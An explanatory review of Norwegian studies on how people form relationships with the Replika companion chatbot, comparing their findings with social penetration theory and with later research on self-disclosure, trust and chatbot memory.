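# Skjuve and Brandtzaeg's studies of how people form relationships with the chatbot Replika

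## Replika, social penetration theory and the four studies

Replika is an app whose users talk to a social chatbot, a program meant for company and emotional conversation rather than for completing tasks. Between 2021 and 2023, Marita Skjuve, Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, Asbjørn Følstad and Knut Inge Fostervold, working in Norway in varying combinations, published four papers on people who had grown close to it. They wanted to know how people form lasting bonds with social chatbots, which they call human–chatbot relationships, and whether a theory of closeness between people can describe these bonds. Skjuve, a researcher at the institute SINTEF and the University of Oslo, later brought three of the papers together in a doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025). The other paper, with Brandtzaeg as first author, is about friendship.

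### Replika in 2020

Eugenia Kuyda, who worked for a San Francisco company that developed chatbots, had the idea for Replika in 2015 after a best friend died in a traffic accident. Kuyda first made a chatbot that resembled the friend, then extended the technology so anyone could create a companion, according to SINTEF's *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an interview with Skjuve. Replika had over six million users by the time of the studies. *My AI Friend* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2022) called it the most popular English-speaking social chatbot in the world.

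In 2020 Replika's replies came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models from OpenAI that produce text by predicting how a passage will continue. Replika asked personal questions, mostly about work, family or life in general, and its personality changed as it gathered more information about the user. Users chose its name, gender, birthday and looks. They also chose a type of relationship ("friend", "romantic", "mentor" or "see where it goes"), which changed how the chatbot behaved. The romantic setting, for instance, allowed sexual role-play, with asterisks to mark actions. Users could start every conversation themselves or turn on a setting that let Replika write first.

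SINTEF reports that Replika added its relationship menu after Skjuve had finished the interviews for the 2021 paper, so those users chose words like "friend" or "girlfriend" without picking them from a list. Participants in the later papers had the menu. Someone who called Replika a friend in December 2020 may have selected that word on a settings screen, which makes the label somewhat weaker evidence of what the person felt. Marketing also encouraged the label, with the app's Google Play listing promoting it as "My AI Friend" in July 2021.

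### Social penetration theory

The social psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how two people become close. They compared a person to an onion. The outer layers hold what anybody can see, such as height or hair colour, and the inner ones hold private matters such as dreams and ambitions. People grow close by letting each other past the layers, mainly through self-disclosure, which means telling another party about oneself.

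Self-disclosure varies in breadth, the range of topics a person will discuss, and in depth, how personal each disclosure is. Researchers distinguish the two slightly differently. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, also counts the detail within a topic and the time spent on it as breadth, and defines depth by how intimate the information seems. Punyanunt-Carter (2022), in *Social penetration theory*, limits breadth to the variety of subjects, and treats moving from naming a favourite film to explaining why it makes one cry as an increase in depth. The Replika papers appear to use breadth in this narrower sense.

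The theory has four classic stages. Suppose Maja and Tom start work in the same office.

1. In the orientation stage they talk about the weather and the commute, and avoid anything that might offend.
2. In the exploratory affective stage they begin to share feelings about fairly safe things, like food and films. Many friendships stay here.
3. In the affective stage Maja tells Tom that her marriage is in trouble. Tom feels free to say that she is handling it badly, so they can now quarrel as well as confide.
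4. In the stable stage they share their most intimate details, and each can predict how the other will react.

Punyanunt-Carter adds a possible fifth stage, depenetration, in which people start to withhold what they used to share. The friendship may end or become more guarded.

Altman and Taylor explained movement through the stages by rewards and costs, an idea they took from the social exchange theory of John Thibaut and Harold Kelley. Telling Tom about the marriage might bring Maja relief and advice. It also exposes her, since Tom could gossip or think less of her. Maja forecasts the outcome, which is rewards minus costs, and goes further if the forecast is good. The companion site to the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, in its outline of *Social Penetration Theory*, gives two thresholds for judging that outcome:

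- The comparison level (CL) is what Maja's past friendships have taught her to expect. If the outcome is above it, she is satisfied.
- The comparison level of alternatives (CLalt) is the best outcome she could get elsewhere at the moment. If the outcome is above it, the friendship is stable.

How stable a relationship is therefore does not always match how satisfying it is. If Maja meets someone she likes better, her CLalt rises and her friendship with Tom weakens, though Tom has done nothing different. If she has nobody else, she may stay in a friendship that disappoints her.

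Reciprocity matters most near the start of a relationship. When Maja confides in Tom, she invites him to share something about as personal, and if he doesn't, she has reason to stop. Disclosure tends to move quickly at first and then slow down, because people guard the inner layers more closely. Most relationships stall before they reach a stable intimate exchange. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop in which people grow closer as they share personal information and then share more because they are closer.

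Critics have mostly objected that this account is too tidy. McGraw Hill's textbook page *Social Penetration Theory* lists several of their objections. Valerian Derlega and colleagues argued in 1993 that disclosure and closeness need not rise together steadily. Leslie Baxter doubted that relationships end by reversing the process through which they grew. Other scholars thought that disclosure might matter much less once a relationship is established. Altman partly accepted the first point and came to treat openness and privacy as opposing pulls that people feel at the same time. It is also unclear how thoroughly the theory has been tested. Taylor and Altman wrote in 1987 that many researchers had borrowed its ideas but few had directly tested its propositions, whereas the *First Look* site says it has testable hypotheses and quantitative research.

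Another part of the theory is hard to apply to a chatbot. According to *First Look*, disclosure is at its best when both parties believe that the outcome exceeds what they could get elsewhere (CLalt), and that this in turn exceeds what they have come to expect (CL). Replika cannot make this comparison, because it has no past friendships to compare with and nothing to lose by confiding. Brandtzaeg and colleagues note that a chatbot has no real experiences or needs, so it cannot truthfully tell the user about its own. Skjuve's thesis nevertheless finds that the relationships developed mostly as the theory would predict, provided the theory is adapted to allow for disclosure that is not mutual and to divide trust into a practical part and an affective one.

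### The four papers

*My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021), the first of the papers, looked back at relationships people had already formed with Replika. Two later longitudinal studies followed new users, and in the friendship paper, participants compared Replika with human friends.

| Year | Participants | Method | Subject | Place in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 people with an established friendship with Replika | Retrospective interviews | How the relationship developed | Paper I |
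| 2022 | 25 recent starters | Interviews over 12 weeks | How relationships form, and how their paths differ | Paper II |
| 2022 | 19 people who regarded Replika as a friend | One interview of about 20 minutes each | What friendship with a chatbot means | Not included |
| 2023 | 28 recent starters | Questionnaires every two weeks for 12 weeks | How self-disclosure develops | Paper III |

For the 2021 paper, Skjuve posted in online forums, such as Facebook pages for Replika users, and interviewed eleven men and seven women by telephone. Their average age was 36, and they came from all over the world. Skjuve asked why they used Replika, what kind of relationship they had, how it had developed and what they got out of it.

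The friendship paper gives the fullest account of its method. The researchers had found the participants through online communities, mainly Facebook and Reddit, and interviewed them in English over Microsoft Teams between December 2020 and January 2021. Each received a $50 gift card. Twelve were men, six were women and one was non-binary. Their ages ran from the twenties to the sixties, and all but two came from Europe or North America. Nine had a human partner. Five had ended their friendship with Replika before the interview. The interviews lasted twenty minutes, which is short for in-depth interviews. Brandtzaeg and colleagues justify the length by saying that the questions were specific and that they already knew the participants from an ongoing study.

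All four papers rely on people's own accounts. The thesis papers and the friendship paper use thematic analysis, which involves coding text and grouping the codes into recurring themes. For the friendship paper, the researchers read the transcripts closely, marked meaningful statements with 82 initial codes, sorted the codes into broader themes, and debated the themes until they agreed on four. They also defined "a few" as one to three participants, "some" as four to ten, "most" as eleven to sixteen, and "nearly all" as seventeen or more.

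However, the themes came only partly from the transcripts. The team began with a framework of traits that scholars associate with human friendship, and judged that it had enough data once those traits were adequately represented. The interviewers also asked directly whether the friendship was voluntary, long-lasting and reciprocal. What participants said about reciprocity can therefore be a finding, but the fact that they talked about it is not. The same caution applies to the 2021 paper, in which social penetration theory guided the research from the outset. Users who are asked about disclosure and closeness will talk about them, so a good fit with the theory is weaker evidence than it would be if they had described the pattern unprompted.

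The four sample sizes add up to 90, but some people are counted more than once. Skjuve's thesis states that the samples of Papers II and III overlap. Brandtzaeg and colleagues drew their 19 participants from a three-month study of Replika users, with interviews every four weeks and a questionnaire every two weeks. That design matches those two papers closely enough that all three almost certainly share one pool of recruits. The 2021 sample was separate. If the other three overlap as much as possible, the four papers rest on as few as 46 people. Agreement among the three later papers is therefore not independent confirmation, because they partly report on the same people, interviewed by the same research group.

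Participants in the longitudinal papers had only recently started using Replika when they were recruited. If the friendship participants came from this group, most of the friendships they described as long-term were probably only months old at the time.

### How far the samples reach

Interviews like these are useful for learning how people understand a bond, including what they call it, what they compare it with, and how they reconcile their affection for Replika with knowing that it is software. A single clear case can establish that an experience exists. Recruiting people who have had the experience is the obvious way to study it, and Brandtzaeg and colleagues chose it deliberately. They contrast their design with an earlier study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, who assigned people with almost no experience of chatbots to talk to one named Kuki and concluded that friendship with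 a chatbot was not yet possible. Those participants may never have wanted a chatbot friend, whereas Brandtzaeg and colleagues recruited people who already had one, so the two designs are biased in opposite directions.

Everyone in the 2021 sample already had a friendship with Replika, which limits what their histories can explain. Even if most of them remember starting out of curiosity, their histories cannot show whether curiosity separates people who form a bond from those who don't, because nobody interviewed people who deleted the app after two days, and they may have been just as curious. Participants who now feel close to Replika may also remember the friendship developing more smoothly than it did.

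The longitudinal study partly addresses this because it recruited people early and could record relationships that stalled or ended. It also followed participants more closely than is usual in the field. In *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, Pi and Hunter (2026) reviewed 17 such studies and found that few tracked how behaviour or wellbeing changed during the study, as opposed to comparing before and after. The study still covered only twelve weeks, which is a short time in a friendship.

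None of the four papers can show how common these bonds are. "Most participants" in the friendship paper means at least eleven of nineteen volunteers, while six million people had used the app. People who join a Replika group on Facebook or Reddit are likely to be keener on it than people who do not, and other studies have drawn on similar groups. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* includes a spring 2019 survey of 66 Replika users, also recruited from sites such as Facebook and Reddit. Seven of the 13 Replika studies reviewed in Ekandjo's *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relied on app reviews, forum discussions or social media posts, which come from people who chose to write about the app. Findings across this literature may agree partly because the studies draw on similar enthusiasts.

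The papers also cannot establish causes. They have no comparison group of similar people without Replika, so when a user reports feeling less lonely, the chatbot is only one possible reason. The friendship interviews, for example, took place in a pandemic winter, when other things were affecting how lonely people felt. Cause is also hard to establish because, according to social penetration theory, disclosure and closeness each increase the other. If a user looks back and reports plenty of both, we can't tell which came first. Fortnightly questionnaires can show the order, but something else in the person's life might still have caused both.

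## How a relationship with Replika starts, deepens or ends

From their interviews with 18 established users, Skjuve and colleagues proposed a first model of how a relationship with Replika develops. The model has three stages, which later papers such as *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) call explorative, affective and stable. Social penetration theory has four stages, and the model appears to merge the first two, orientation and exploratory affective, because users turned to emotional subjects so soon.

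### The 2021 model

The relationships usually began superficially, out of curiosity. Skjuve told SINTEF that most of the 18 had not been looking for a companion and were mainly interested in the technology. One woman started using Replika because it was "just sort of a fun little thing to do". She later called it intimate and close, "an actual sort of relationship kind of thing". Her account begins much like the theory's orientation stage, in which people keep to safe subjects. But Maja talks to Tom about the weather to avoid offending a new colleague, whereas a new Replika user is mostly finding out what the program can do.

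Not everybody starts using Replika out of curiosity. Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, interviewed 14 users, and most said they had downloaded the app because they were lonely and wanted someone to talk to, especially during the pandemic. One worked opposite hours to his wife, so nobody was home when he got back. Xie and Pentina argue that stage models describe these relationships but don't explain what causes them, so they use attachment theory, John Bowlby's account of how a frightened child seeks out a caregiver, which other researchers have extended to adults. On this view, people seek comfort when they are distressed, and they become attached to Replika if its replies make them feel supported and secure.

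The two theories are compatible, since one concerns why a person needs company and the other how closeness grows once two parties are talking. Lonely users might pass through the superficial stage faster than curious ones, but neither study tested this. Heavy use did not always lead to attachment. Nine of Xie and Pentina's 14 users felt some attachment, but one man who had raised two Replikas to high experience levels felt none, because he considered them "merely programs".

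In the next stage of the 2021 model, users explored their feelings with Replika, and their trust and self-disclosure grew. Skjuve and colleagues list the "rapid onset of affective exploration" among the paper's main findings. According to the theory, people are slow to discuss their feelings because each disclosure carries a risk, as it did when Maja told Tom about her marriage. Skjuve explains the faster start by saying that Replika users did not expect to be judged, so they shared secrets earlier than they would with a person. In the theory's terms, they saw less risk in disclosure and so expected sooner that its rewards would outweigh the risks.

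The app also encourages emotional talk. When Skjuve tried the relationship menu for the SINTEF interview, she set up a romantic partner and named it Antoine. It began by telling her that she could tell it everything and complimenting its name, with a smiley and a row of hearts. The 18 users gave their interviews before the menu existed, so Replika may have greeted them less effusively.

In the stable stage, people may talk to Replika less often but still value the relationship. This roughly matches the theory, which defines stability by how much two people share and how well they can predict each other, not by how often they meet. Less contact may also harm the relationship less than it would harm a friendship between people. A neglected friend can find other friends, while one man in the study by Brandtzaeg and colleagues described his Replika as in "animated suspension" until he returned.

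However, relationships also fade through declining contact. The 2021 study recruited people with an established friendship, so it was likely to find cases in which talking less had done no harm. Its model also stops at the stable stage, whereas stage theories of human relationships often cover endings. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) points out that people can move through Altman and Taylor's stages in both directions, and that a related model by the communication scholar Mark Knapp has five stages of coming together and five of parting. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) adapts Knapp's model to AI companions, but its three stages also end with bonding.

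### What the twelve-week study changed

*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 25 new Replika users. Their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but users began to disclose personal information at different times, and what happened afterwards also varied. The 2021 model is therefore better read as one common path than as a sequence every user follows.

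"Gradual" is hard to reconcile with the "rapid" emotional exploration described in the earlier paper. Perhaps the 18 users, looking back, remembered the early weeks as shorter than they were. Or they may have opened up unusually quickly, since people who liked Replika immediately are more likely to have become long-term users. Both descriptions could also be right, if people talk about their feelings early but only slowly come to feel close.

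Relationships seemed to grow closer when users could do a variety of things with Replika and when it met their deeper needs for social contact and self-reflection. *A Qualitative Exploration of Human* lists greater self-reflection among the rewards that may explain why some relationships went further than others. The thesis presents this as an assumption, which the interviews could not have proved. Variety may matter more with a chatbot than with a person, because a person has news of their own life to share and Replika does not.

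Unpredictable events and technical difficulties held relationships back, and sometimes users ended them. In the friendship interviews, whose participants probably came from the same pool, people told Brandtzaeg and colleagues that Replika forgot earlier conversations and could not follow some subjects. One woman found it harder when Replika did not start the conversation, because she had to think of something to say. She was still using it, so faults like these do not always end a friendship. Altman and Taylor's theory can count them as costs, but they differ from the costs of confiding in a person. Maja worries about what Tom will do with her secret, while a Replika user may have more reason to worry that the software will stop working as it did, as happened in 2023.

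Brandtzaeg and colleagues also list each participant's circumstances, which allows a rough check on another part of the theory. If the stability of a relationship depends on the alternatives a person has, people with a human partner should be more likely to leave Replika. Four of the nine participants with a partner had ended the friendship, compared with one of the ten single participants. This fits the prediction, but with so few people a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The single participant who had left, a woman in her fifties, said she had really enjoyed having Replika as a friend, which fits the theory's distinction between a satisfying relationship and a stable one.

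*Tailored to you* cites the longitudinal study as showing that sustained use can make people feel close and emotionally safe. This is accurate for the relationships that grew, but it leaves out the ones that users abandoned, which are the study's main addition to the 2021 model.

### A chatbot that people tired of

The strongest evidence against the Replika studies comes from Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University. They asked 118 people to talk to Mitsuku, a social chatbot now called Kuki, seven times over three weeks. After each conversation the participants filled in a questionnaire about:

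- how socially attractive they found the chatbot
- how much they disclosed
- the quality of the interaction
- intimacy
- empathy
- how competently the chatbot communicated

These measures fell as the conversations went on, and feelings of friendship were low.

The participants, mostly students, had liked Mitsuku at first. The researchers told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that people found it funny and were impressed by how much it knew, but felt disappointed after a few chats. It repeated itself, barely recalled earlier conversations, kept reminding them that it was a robot, and was predictable once the novelty had gone. These relationships also began with curiosity, but most went no further.

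Brandtzaeg and colleagues object that these participants had almost no experience of chatbots, that the interaction was "forced" and that Replika was more advanced. The last point is persuasive. Chatbots like Mitsuku typically followed scripts, while Replika used a language model and, according to Xie and Pentina, favoured replies that earlier users had voted for. Many complaints about Mitsuku concerned faults that better software could fix. But Replika users also complained about its memory and became friends with it anyway, so a better chatbot probably explains much, but not all, of the difference.

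The Oslo group's point about experience is weaker. In a later analysis of the transcripts, *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022) found that 60 randomly chosen participants had above-average experience with chatbots. They had used them most often for customer service, and none had talked to Kuki before. The Oslo group could have better defended the narrower claim that the participants had little experience of chatbots as company.

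The interaction was artificial. Participants got a reminder every three days and had to talk for at least five minutes, so someone could complete the study after little more than half an hour with the chatbot. Replika users could talk whenever they felt like it and stop when bored. This contrast could easily explain some of the difference in results, but it also limits the conclusions the Replika papers can support. If bonds form mainly among people who choose a companion app and keep using it, the 2021 model describes those people and may not describe what would happen if Replika were given to anyone else. The two groups of researchers used different chatbots, kinds of participants and settings, so comparing their results cannot show which of these mattered most.

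In the transcripts, participants' disclosures did not change significantly in amount or intimacy over the seven conversations, although the questionnaires had shown self-disclosure falling. Sixty people may be too few to reveal a small decline. Even so, Croes and colleagues found that participants disclosed more than the chatbot did, and more intimately, while the wider group reported little friendship. People can evidently keep telling a chatbot about themselves without coming to see it as a friend.

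Part of the conflict may come from the studies' methods. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis from Radboud University, observes that the contradictory findings divide between laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in natural settings. The Tilburg study did measure a group, though "laboratory" is slightly misleading because participants could talk to Mitsuku wherever they liked. A group's average can fall while a few people grow closer to the chatbot, and the Replika researchers sought out people like those few. The longitudinal Replika study found that some relationships grew and others ended, so it is easier to reconcile with the Tilburg result than the 2021 paper is.

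### What people bring from an earlier companion

For *How AI Companionship Develops*, a study from October 2025, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people in the United States who used Replika or Character.ai, another companion app. They asked how users saw their companion, how they interacted with it and how attached they were. When the researchers considered several aspects of the interaction together, engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence, but disclosure did not. They suggest that companionship may deepen through continued interaction even when people share little that is very personal. This fits the Oslo group's finding about varied activities better than it fits a theory that puts disclosure at the centre. However, people who are already attached to a companion may also engage with it more.

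Next, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot, which the researchers called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies brief. It had no designed personality but could draw on its earlier conversations with the participant. After each session, participants rated it on the same 22 measures they had already used for their own companions.

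In the first week, many of Study Bot's ratings were close to those participants had given their own companions. The gap widened on 16 of the 22 measures in the second week and began to narrow in the third. The early drop looks like the fading novelty that Croes and Antheunis reported, but here the ratings partly recovered. Study Bot's access to earlier conversations may have helped, since forgetfulness was one of the complaints about Mitsuku.

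Hwang and colleagues describe this as convergence, but nine measures still differed significantly in the fourth and final week, including how intense the relationship felt and how deeply people disclosed. The researchers project that most of the gaps would close after another two to four sessions. They base this on U-shaped curves fitted to four weekly ratings, and such curves keep rising after their lowest point whether or not people's feelings do. Dropout may also have made the result look stronger, because only 84 people completed the fourth week and those who engaged less with Study Bot were more likely to leave.

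The clearest finding is that participants' ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure. Someone who already has an AI companion apparently carries some of those feelings over to a new chatbot, and may skip much of the superficial stage in the 2021 model. This gives some support to a narrower version of the Oslo group's argument about experience, limited to experience with companion chatbots, because asking customer-service bots about deliveries would do little to prepare someone to confide in Mitsuku. But all of Hwang's participants already used companion apps, and people who warm to chatbots easily may be more likely both to take up Replika and to rate any later chatbot highly. Separating that disposition from the effect of experience would require giving the same chatbot to people who had never had an AI companion.

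## Trust and self-disclosure

In their 2021 model, Skjuve and colleagues explain growing closeness as a loop. Users find Replika accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, so they come to trust it. They then tell it more about themselves, the relationship grows closer, and the next disclosure presumably becomes easier. The researchers put trust near the start of the loop because they hold that self-disclosure depends on it.

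### Two bases of trust

Skjuve and Brandtzaeg describe trust in Replika as partly practical and partly emotional. Maja, for example, might trust a chatbot both because she expects that nobody at work will see the conversation and because it has come to feel like a friend.

A later study of other chatbots suggests how trust and self-disclosure might develop together. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly used programs such as ChatGPT for emotional support. They kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Seventeen felt safer from judgment, or from having their secrets passed on, than they would with a person. One reasoned that AI "can't form opinions about you", which is more a belief about how software works than a feeling of being accepted. Eleven described habitual use and growing emotional closeness, which Volpato and colleagues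 place in the later stages of trust, after people have checked the chatbot's information and learned to steer its replies.

Replika users seem to have reached emotional subjects faster than Volpato's participants, perhaps because Replika is presented as a companion from the first message. Nine of Volpato's participants had first used AI for other purposes and drifted into emotional talk.

Trusting a chatbot is also different from trusting the company that runs it. When someone confides in a friend, the main risk is that the friend might gossip, but when someone confides in Replika, a company handles the data. Six of Volpato's participants worried about what companies would do with their information. Guro Skåltveit of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, speaking about chatbots in general, told SINTEF that users should read the privacy policy and should not give personal information to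 a service without one. Users who feel free from judgment may overlook this privacy risk.

The 18 users' trust and disclosure grew during the same stage, so the interviews don't establish which came first. A user might tell Replika something minor, find that nothing bad happens, and trust it more as a result.

### Disclosure without an exchange

Social penetration theory expects a person who hears a confidence to share one in return, which shows trust and gives each person a secret to keep for the other. Replika has no secrets to share, so *A Qualitative Exploration of Human* suggests amending the theory to allow for closeness that grows even when only one party has anything to disclose.

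This might work for a few reasons. If Maja sees little risk in confiding, she has less need to hear a secret in return. Some people, whom psychologists call "openers", are also good at getting others to talk without saying much about themselves, and *Tailored to you* suggests that responsive, validating AI can have the same effect. Questions seem to help too, since participants in the Mitsuku transcripts disclosed more when the chatbot asked more of them. But they reported little friendship with Mitsuku, so getting people to disclose is evidently not enough to create a friendship.

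Some users may not experience the exchange as one-sided. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite earlier research in which users saw Replika as a partner with emotional needs and felt that they and the chatbot had obligations to each other. The original theory might need little change for these users, because they believe they are getting something back.

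Once amended to drop mutual disclosure, social penetration theory describes only how one person comes to feel close, which makes it easier to fit to interviews and harder to refute. Researchers could test how much mutual disclosure still matters by comparing a chatbot that only asks questions and responds to the answers with one that also shares an invented past.

### What counts as personal

In the 2023 study, users talked to Replika about a broad range of topics, from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Social penetration theory predicts the opposite, since people usually find more to talk about as they grow closer.

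The range of topics may narrow because established users sometimes talk to Replika less often, or because they settle on the subjects it handles well. Either way, the narrowing is somewhat hard to reconcile with the longitudinal study's finding that varied interactions brought people closer, unless variety matters mainly at the beginning.

The depth of self-disclosure could develop in at least four ways, depending on the rewards and costs that users perceived, so the steady deepening that the theory describes is only one of them. Users could also experience conversations about daily activities, or play and fantasy, as personal or intimate.

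This last finding creates a problem for anyone who measures depth from transcripts. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, use a language model to look for three kinds of disclosure in a message (informational, cognitive and emotional) and to rate any that it finds as low or high. The ratings combine into four levels:

- D1, public: the message contains none of the three.
- D2, personal preferences: it contains at least one, and all are low.
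- D3, personal meaning: exactly one is high.
- D4, emotional vulnerability: two or more are high.

Suppose Maja's marriage has ended and she lives alone. Every evening she tells Replika what she cooked and whether she went for a walk. This scheme would probably rate her messages D1 or D2, because they contain everyday facts and no distress. Zhang and colleagues likewise class brief mentions of daily routines as low disclosure. But Maja used to tell these things to her spouse, and nobody else asks about them now, so this may be her most intimate conversation of the day. Conversely, someone who has described a childhood trauma to a dozen doctors might feel little when typing it again, though the message would score D4.

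A coder's rating is more useful for judging how much harm a leaked conversation could do, but Maja's own rating is probably better for explaining closeness, since the theory depends on what people feel they gain and risk by disclosing.

Maja's example may also be harder to explain with Altman and Taylor's theory, which treats deeper disclosures as riskier. She risks almost nothing by mentioning soup, so if the conversation still feels intimate, the intimacy must come from something else, perhaps from having a regular listener. That is arguably a bigger departure from the theory than the lack of mutual disclosure.

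The difference between coders and users might also help explain why participants in the Mitsuku study reported disclosing less over time while a sample of transcripts showed no significant change. *Tailored to you* measures disclosure with both questionnaires and automated analysis of messages, so it can show where the two measures disagree.

### Whether disclosure makes people feel close

There is good experimental evidence that disclosure can bring people together. Kwok and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Arthur Aron and colleagues in which people became closer by answering increasingly personal questions, and later work by Susan Sprecher in which small talk did not have the same effect. They also cite Annabell Ho and colleagues, who found in 2018 that disclosing to a chatbot could have emotional and relational effects comparable to those of disclosing to a person.

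It is less clear that disclosure explains why some long-term users become attached to a companion app and others don't. In Hwang's survey, disclosure did not predict attachment once the researchers took engagement into account. Something else, such as a lack of company, might also produce both disclosure and closeness. Among the 1,131 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, people with fewer close contacts disclosed more to chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship.

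Researchers who follow people from one conversation to the next can at least see which change comes first. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) asked 24 university students to talk to a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. InteLLA ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and could retrieve parts of earlier conversations. After the first day, it opened each session by mentioning something from a previous one.

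After every session, the students rated ten statements on a seven-point scale. Two of them measured what the researchers call self-disclosure, meaning how comfortable the student felt discussing a wide range of topics and discussing personal matters. These roughly match breadth and depth, but they measure willingness to disclose, and a student who felt comfortable might still disclose little. The other statements covered familiarity, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment.

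Comfort with disclosure was the only measure that clearly rose, by about 0.08 points per session, or 0.7 points from the first session to the last. Sumida and colleagues then tested whether each measure predicted the others at the next session, controlling for each student's usual ratings and the general trend. When a student rated InteLLA's memory one point higher, their comfort with disclosure was about 0.17 points higher at the next session. The researchers tested 20 such links, so about one would probably appear by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain this one (p = 0.001).

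Each additional point of comfort with disclosure was linked to about 0.5 more points of enjoyment. Multiplying this by the link between memory and comfort gives an indirect link between memory and later enjoyment of 0.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16). Memory had almost no direct link to later enjoyment. The researchers conclude that feeling remembered makes later conversations more enjoyable because it helps people open up.

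The first half of that chain has better support than the second. Students rated disclosure and enjoyment after the same session, so the ratings cannot show which came first, and enjoyment in one session also predicted more comfort with disclosure in the next. "Perceived memory" is also a somewhat loose measure, because one of its two statements was about whether InteLLA understood the student. Every student used the same memory system, so the study compared impressions of InteLLA's memory rather than agents with and without memory.

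Comfort with disclosure did not significantly predict how familiar InteLLA felt at the next session, which is the result most relevant to the Replika loop. Over the ten days, the students became more willing to confide, but on average their familiarity with the agent barely changed and they did not feel that it empathised with them more. With 24 students and so little conversation, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

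I would therefore put more weight on how the chatbot responds in the loop between self-disclosure and closeness. One of Sumida's participants said that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and repeated its questions, after which they stopped trying to build a relationship and treated it as speaking practice. Their disclosure had little chance to produce closeness because the chatbot didn't retain it.

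### How later researchers use the findings

Sumida and colleagues cite the 2022 longitudinal study as evidence that relationships with chatbots do not always grow steadily and that rewards and costs affect their course. This is a fair summary. Kwok and colleagues cite the same study for the simpler claim that disclosure to AI becomes more personal over repeated sessions, which leaves out the variation between users that the Oslo group stressed.

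Kwok and colleagues cite the 2021 and 2022 papers but not the 2023 paper, which is the one about conversation topics and depth. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) cites all three. In their appendix, Kwok and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the findings that everyday life was the most common topic and that users saw emotional and physically intimate conversations as relatively deep. These sound like results from the 2023 paper, so the citation may be a mistake, although the two samples overlap and both papers could contain similar findings.

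The mistake, if it is one, has little effect on their experiment. Kwok and colleagues wanted to know whether a user's earlier disclosures change how language models respond to the same message. They drew six topics from the Oslo study and another study of Replika: career, friendship, family, romantic relationships, plans for the future and social belonging. They then used a language model to simulate users with invented lives. Some users disclosed more and more, some began with intimate matters and then disclosed less, and others stayed at one level. These varied patterns fit the Oslo findings better than Kwok's summary of them does.

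Four models then received matching test messages after different conversation histories. Their replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%), most often in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's account of a situation. The total amount of deep disclosure seemed to matter more than its order or its most intimate moment. In one conversation, a simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then spent several turns on practical matters. When the user mentioned looking for a project's marking criteria, the model gave advice in case the search brought on another attack.

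The Oslo papers rely on users' descriptions of Replika, so Kwok's experiment adds evidence about the chatbot's side of the conversation, including the first step of the loop. In a second comparison, all eight models scored higher on empathy, validation and agreement than human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. The acceptance that users found in Replika may therefore be common among chatbots, or at least among current ones, which are far more capable than the models Replika used in 2020.

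Kwok and colleagues do not know whether people would find a reminder of their panic attacks attentive or unnecessary, and they cannot find out from simulated users. Sumida's results suggest that feeling remembered encourages people to confide, but InteLLA's reminders were mostly friendly openings to a five-minute chat. Reminding users of something painful after they have moved on to practical matters could just as well make them more careful about what they say next.

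## What users gained, what the friendship lacked and what they risked

Brandtzaeg and colleagues asked their 19 participants to describe a friendship with another person and then compare it with their friendship with Replika. Both sets of answers fell under the same four themes: reciprocity, trust, similarity and availability. Participants liked how available Replika was and felt safe confiding in it. Nearly all said they had too little in common with it, and their feelings about reciprocity were mixed.

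### A friendship built around the user

The researchers divide reciprocity into an "us" side and a "me" side. Most participants talked about "us" and "each other", and said that they and Replika cared for one another. A woman in her twenties called the friendship "pretty equal", saying that Replika got in touch when it was lonely and she did the same when she felt down. One man thought Replika gained from their conversations by becoming smarter. But most participants, including some of the same people, also described a friendship that revolved around them.

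Most participants felt they were Replika's whole world, so some felt responsible for it. The man who pictured his Replika in "animated suspension" between conversations believed its programming made it resist any break-up, so it was "not completely free in the relationship". A few participants felt guilty about this, and the friendship then seemed less voluntary for them too.

Some users also noticed that they had a lot of power in the friendship, because Replika tended to follow their lead, and they often disliked having it. A man in his thirties called Replika "ultimately subservient to you". His friendship was one of the five that had ended by the time of the interview, although he did not give Replika's subservience as his reason for leaving.

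For participants, trusting a friend meant being able to count on them in hard times, and for one participant it included getting advice they might not want to hear. Trusting Replika mostly meant being able to say anything without worrying about the reaction. Tom is a good friend to Maja partly because he will tell her that she is handling her marriage badly. Replika's makers advertised it as "always on your side", and a chatbot like that is easier to confide in but probably less likely to disagree.

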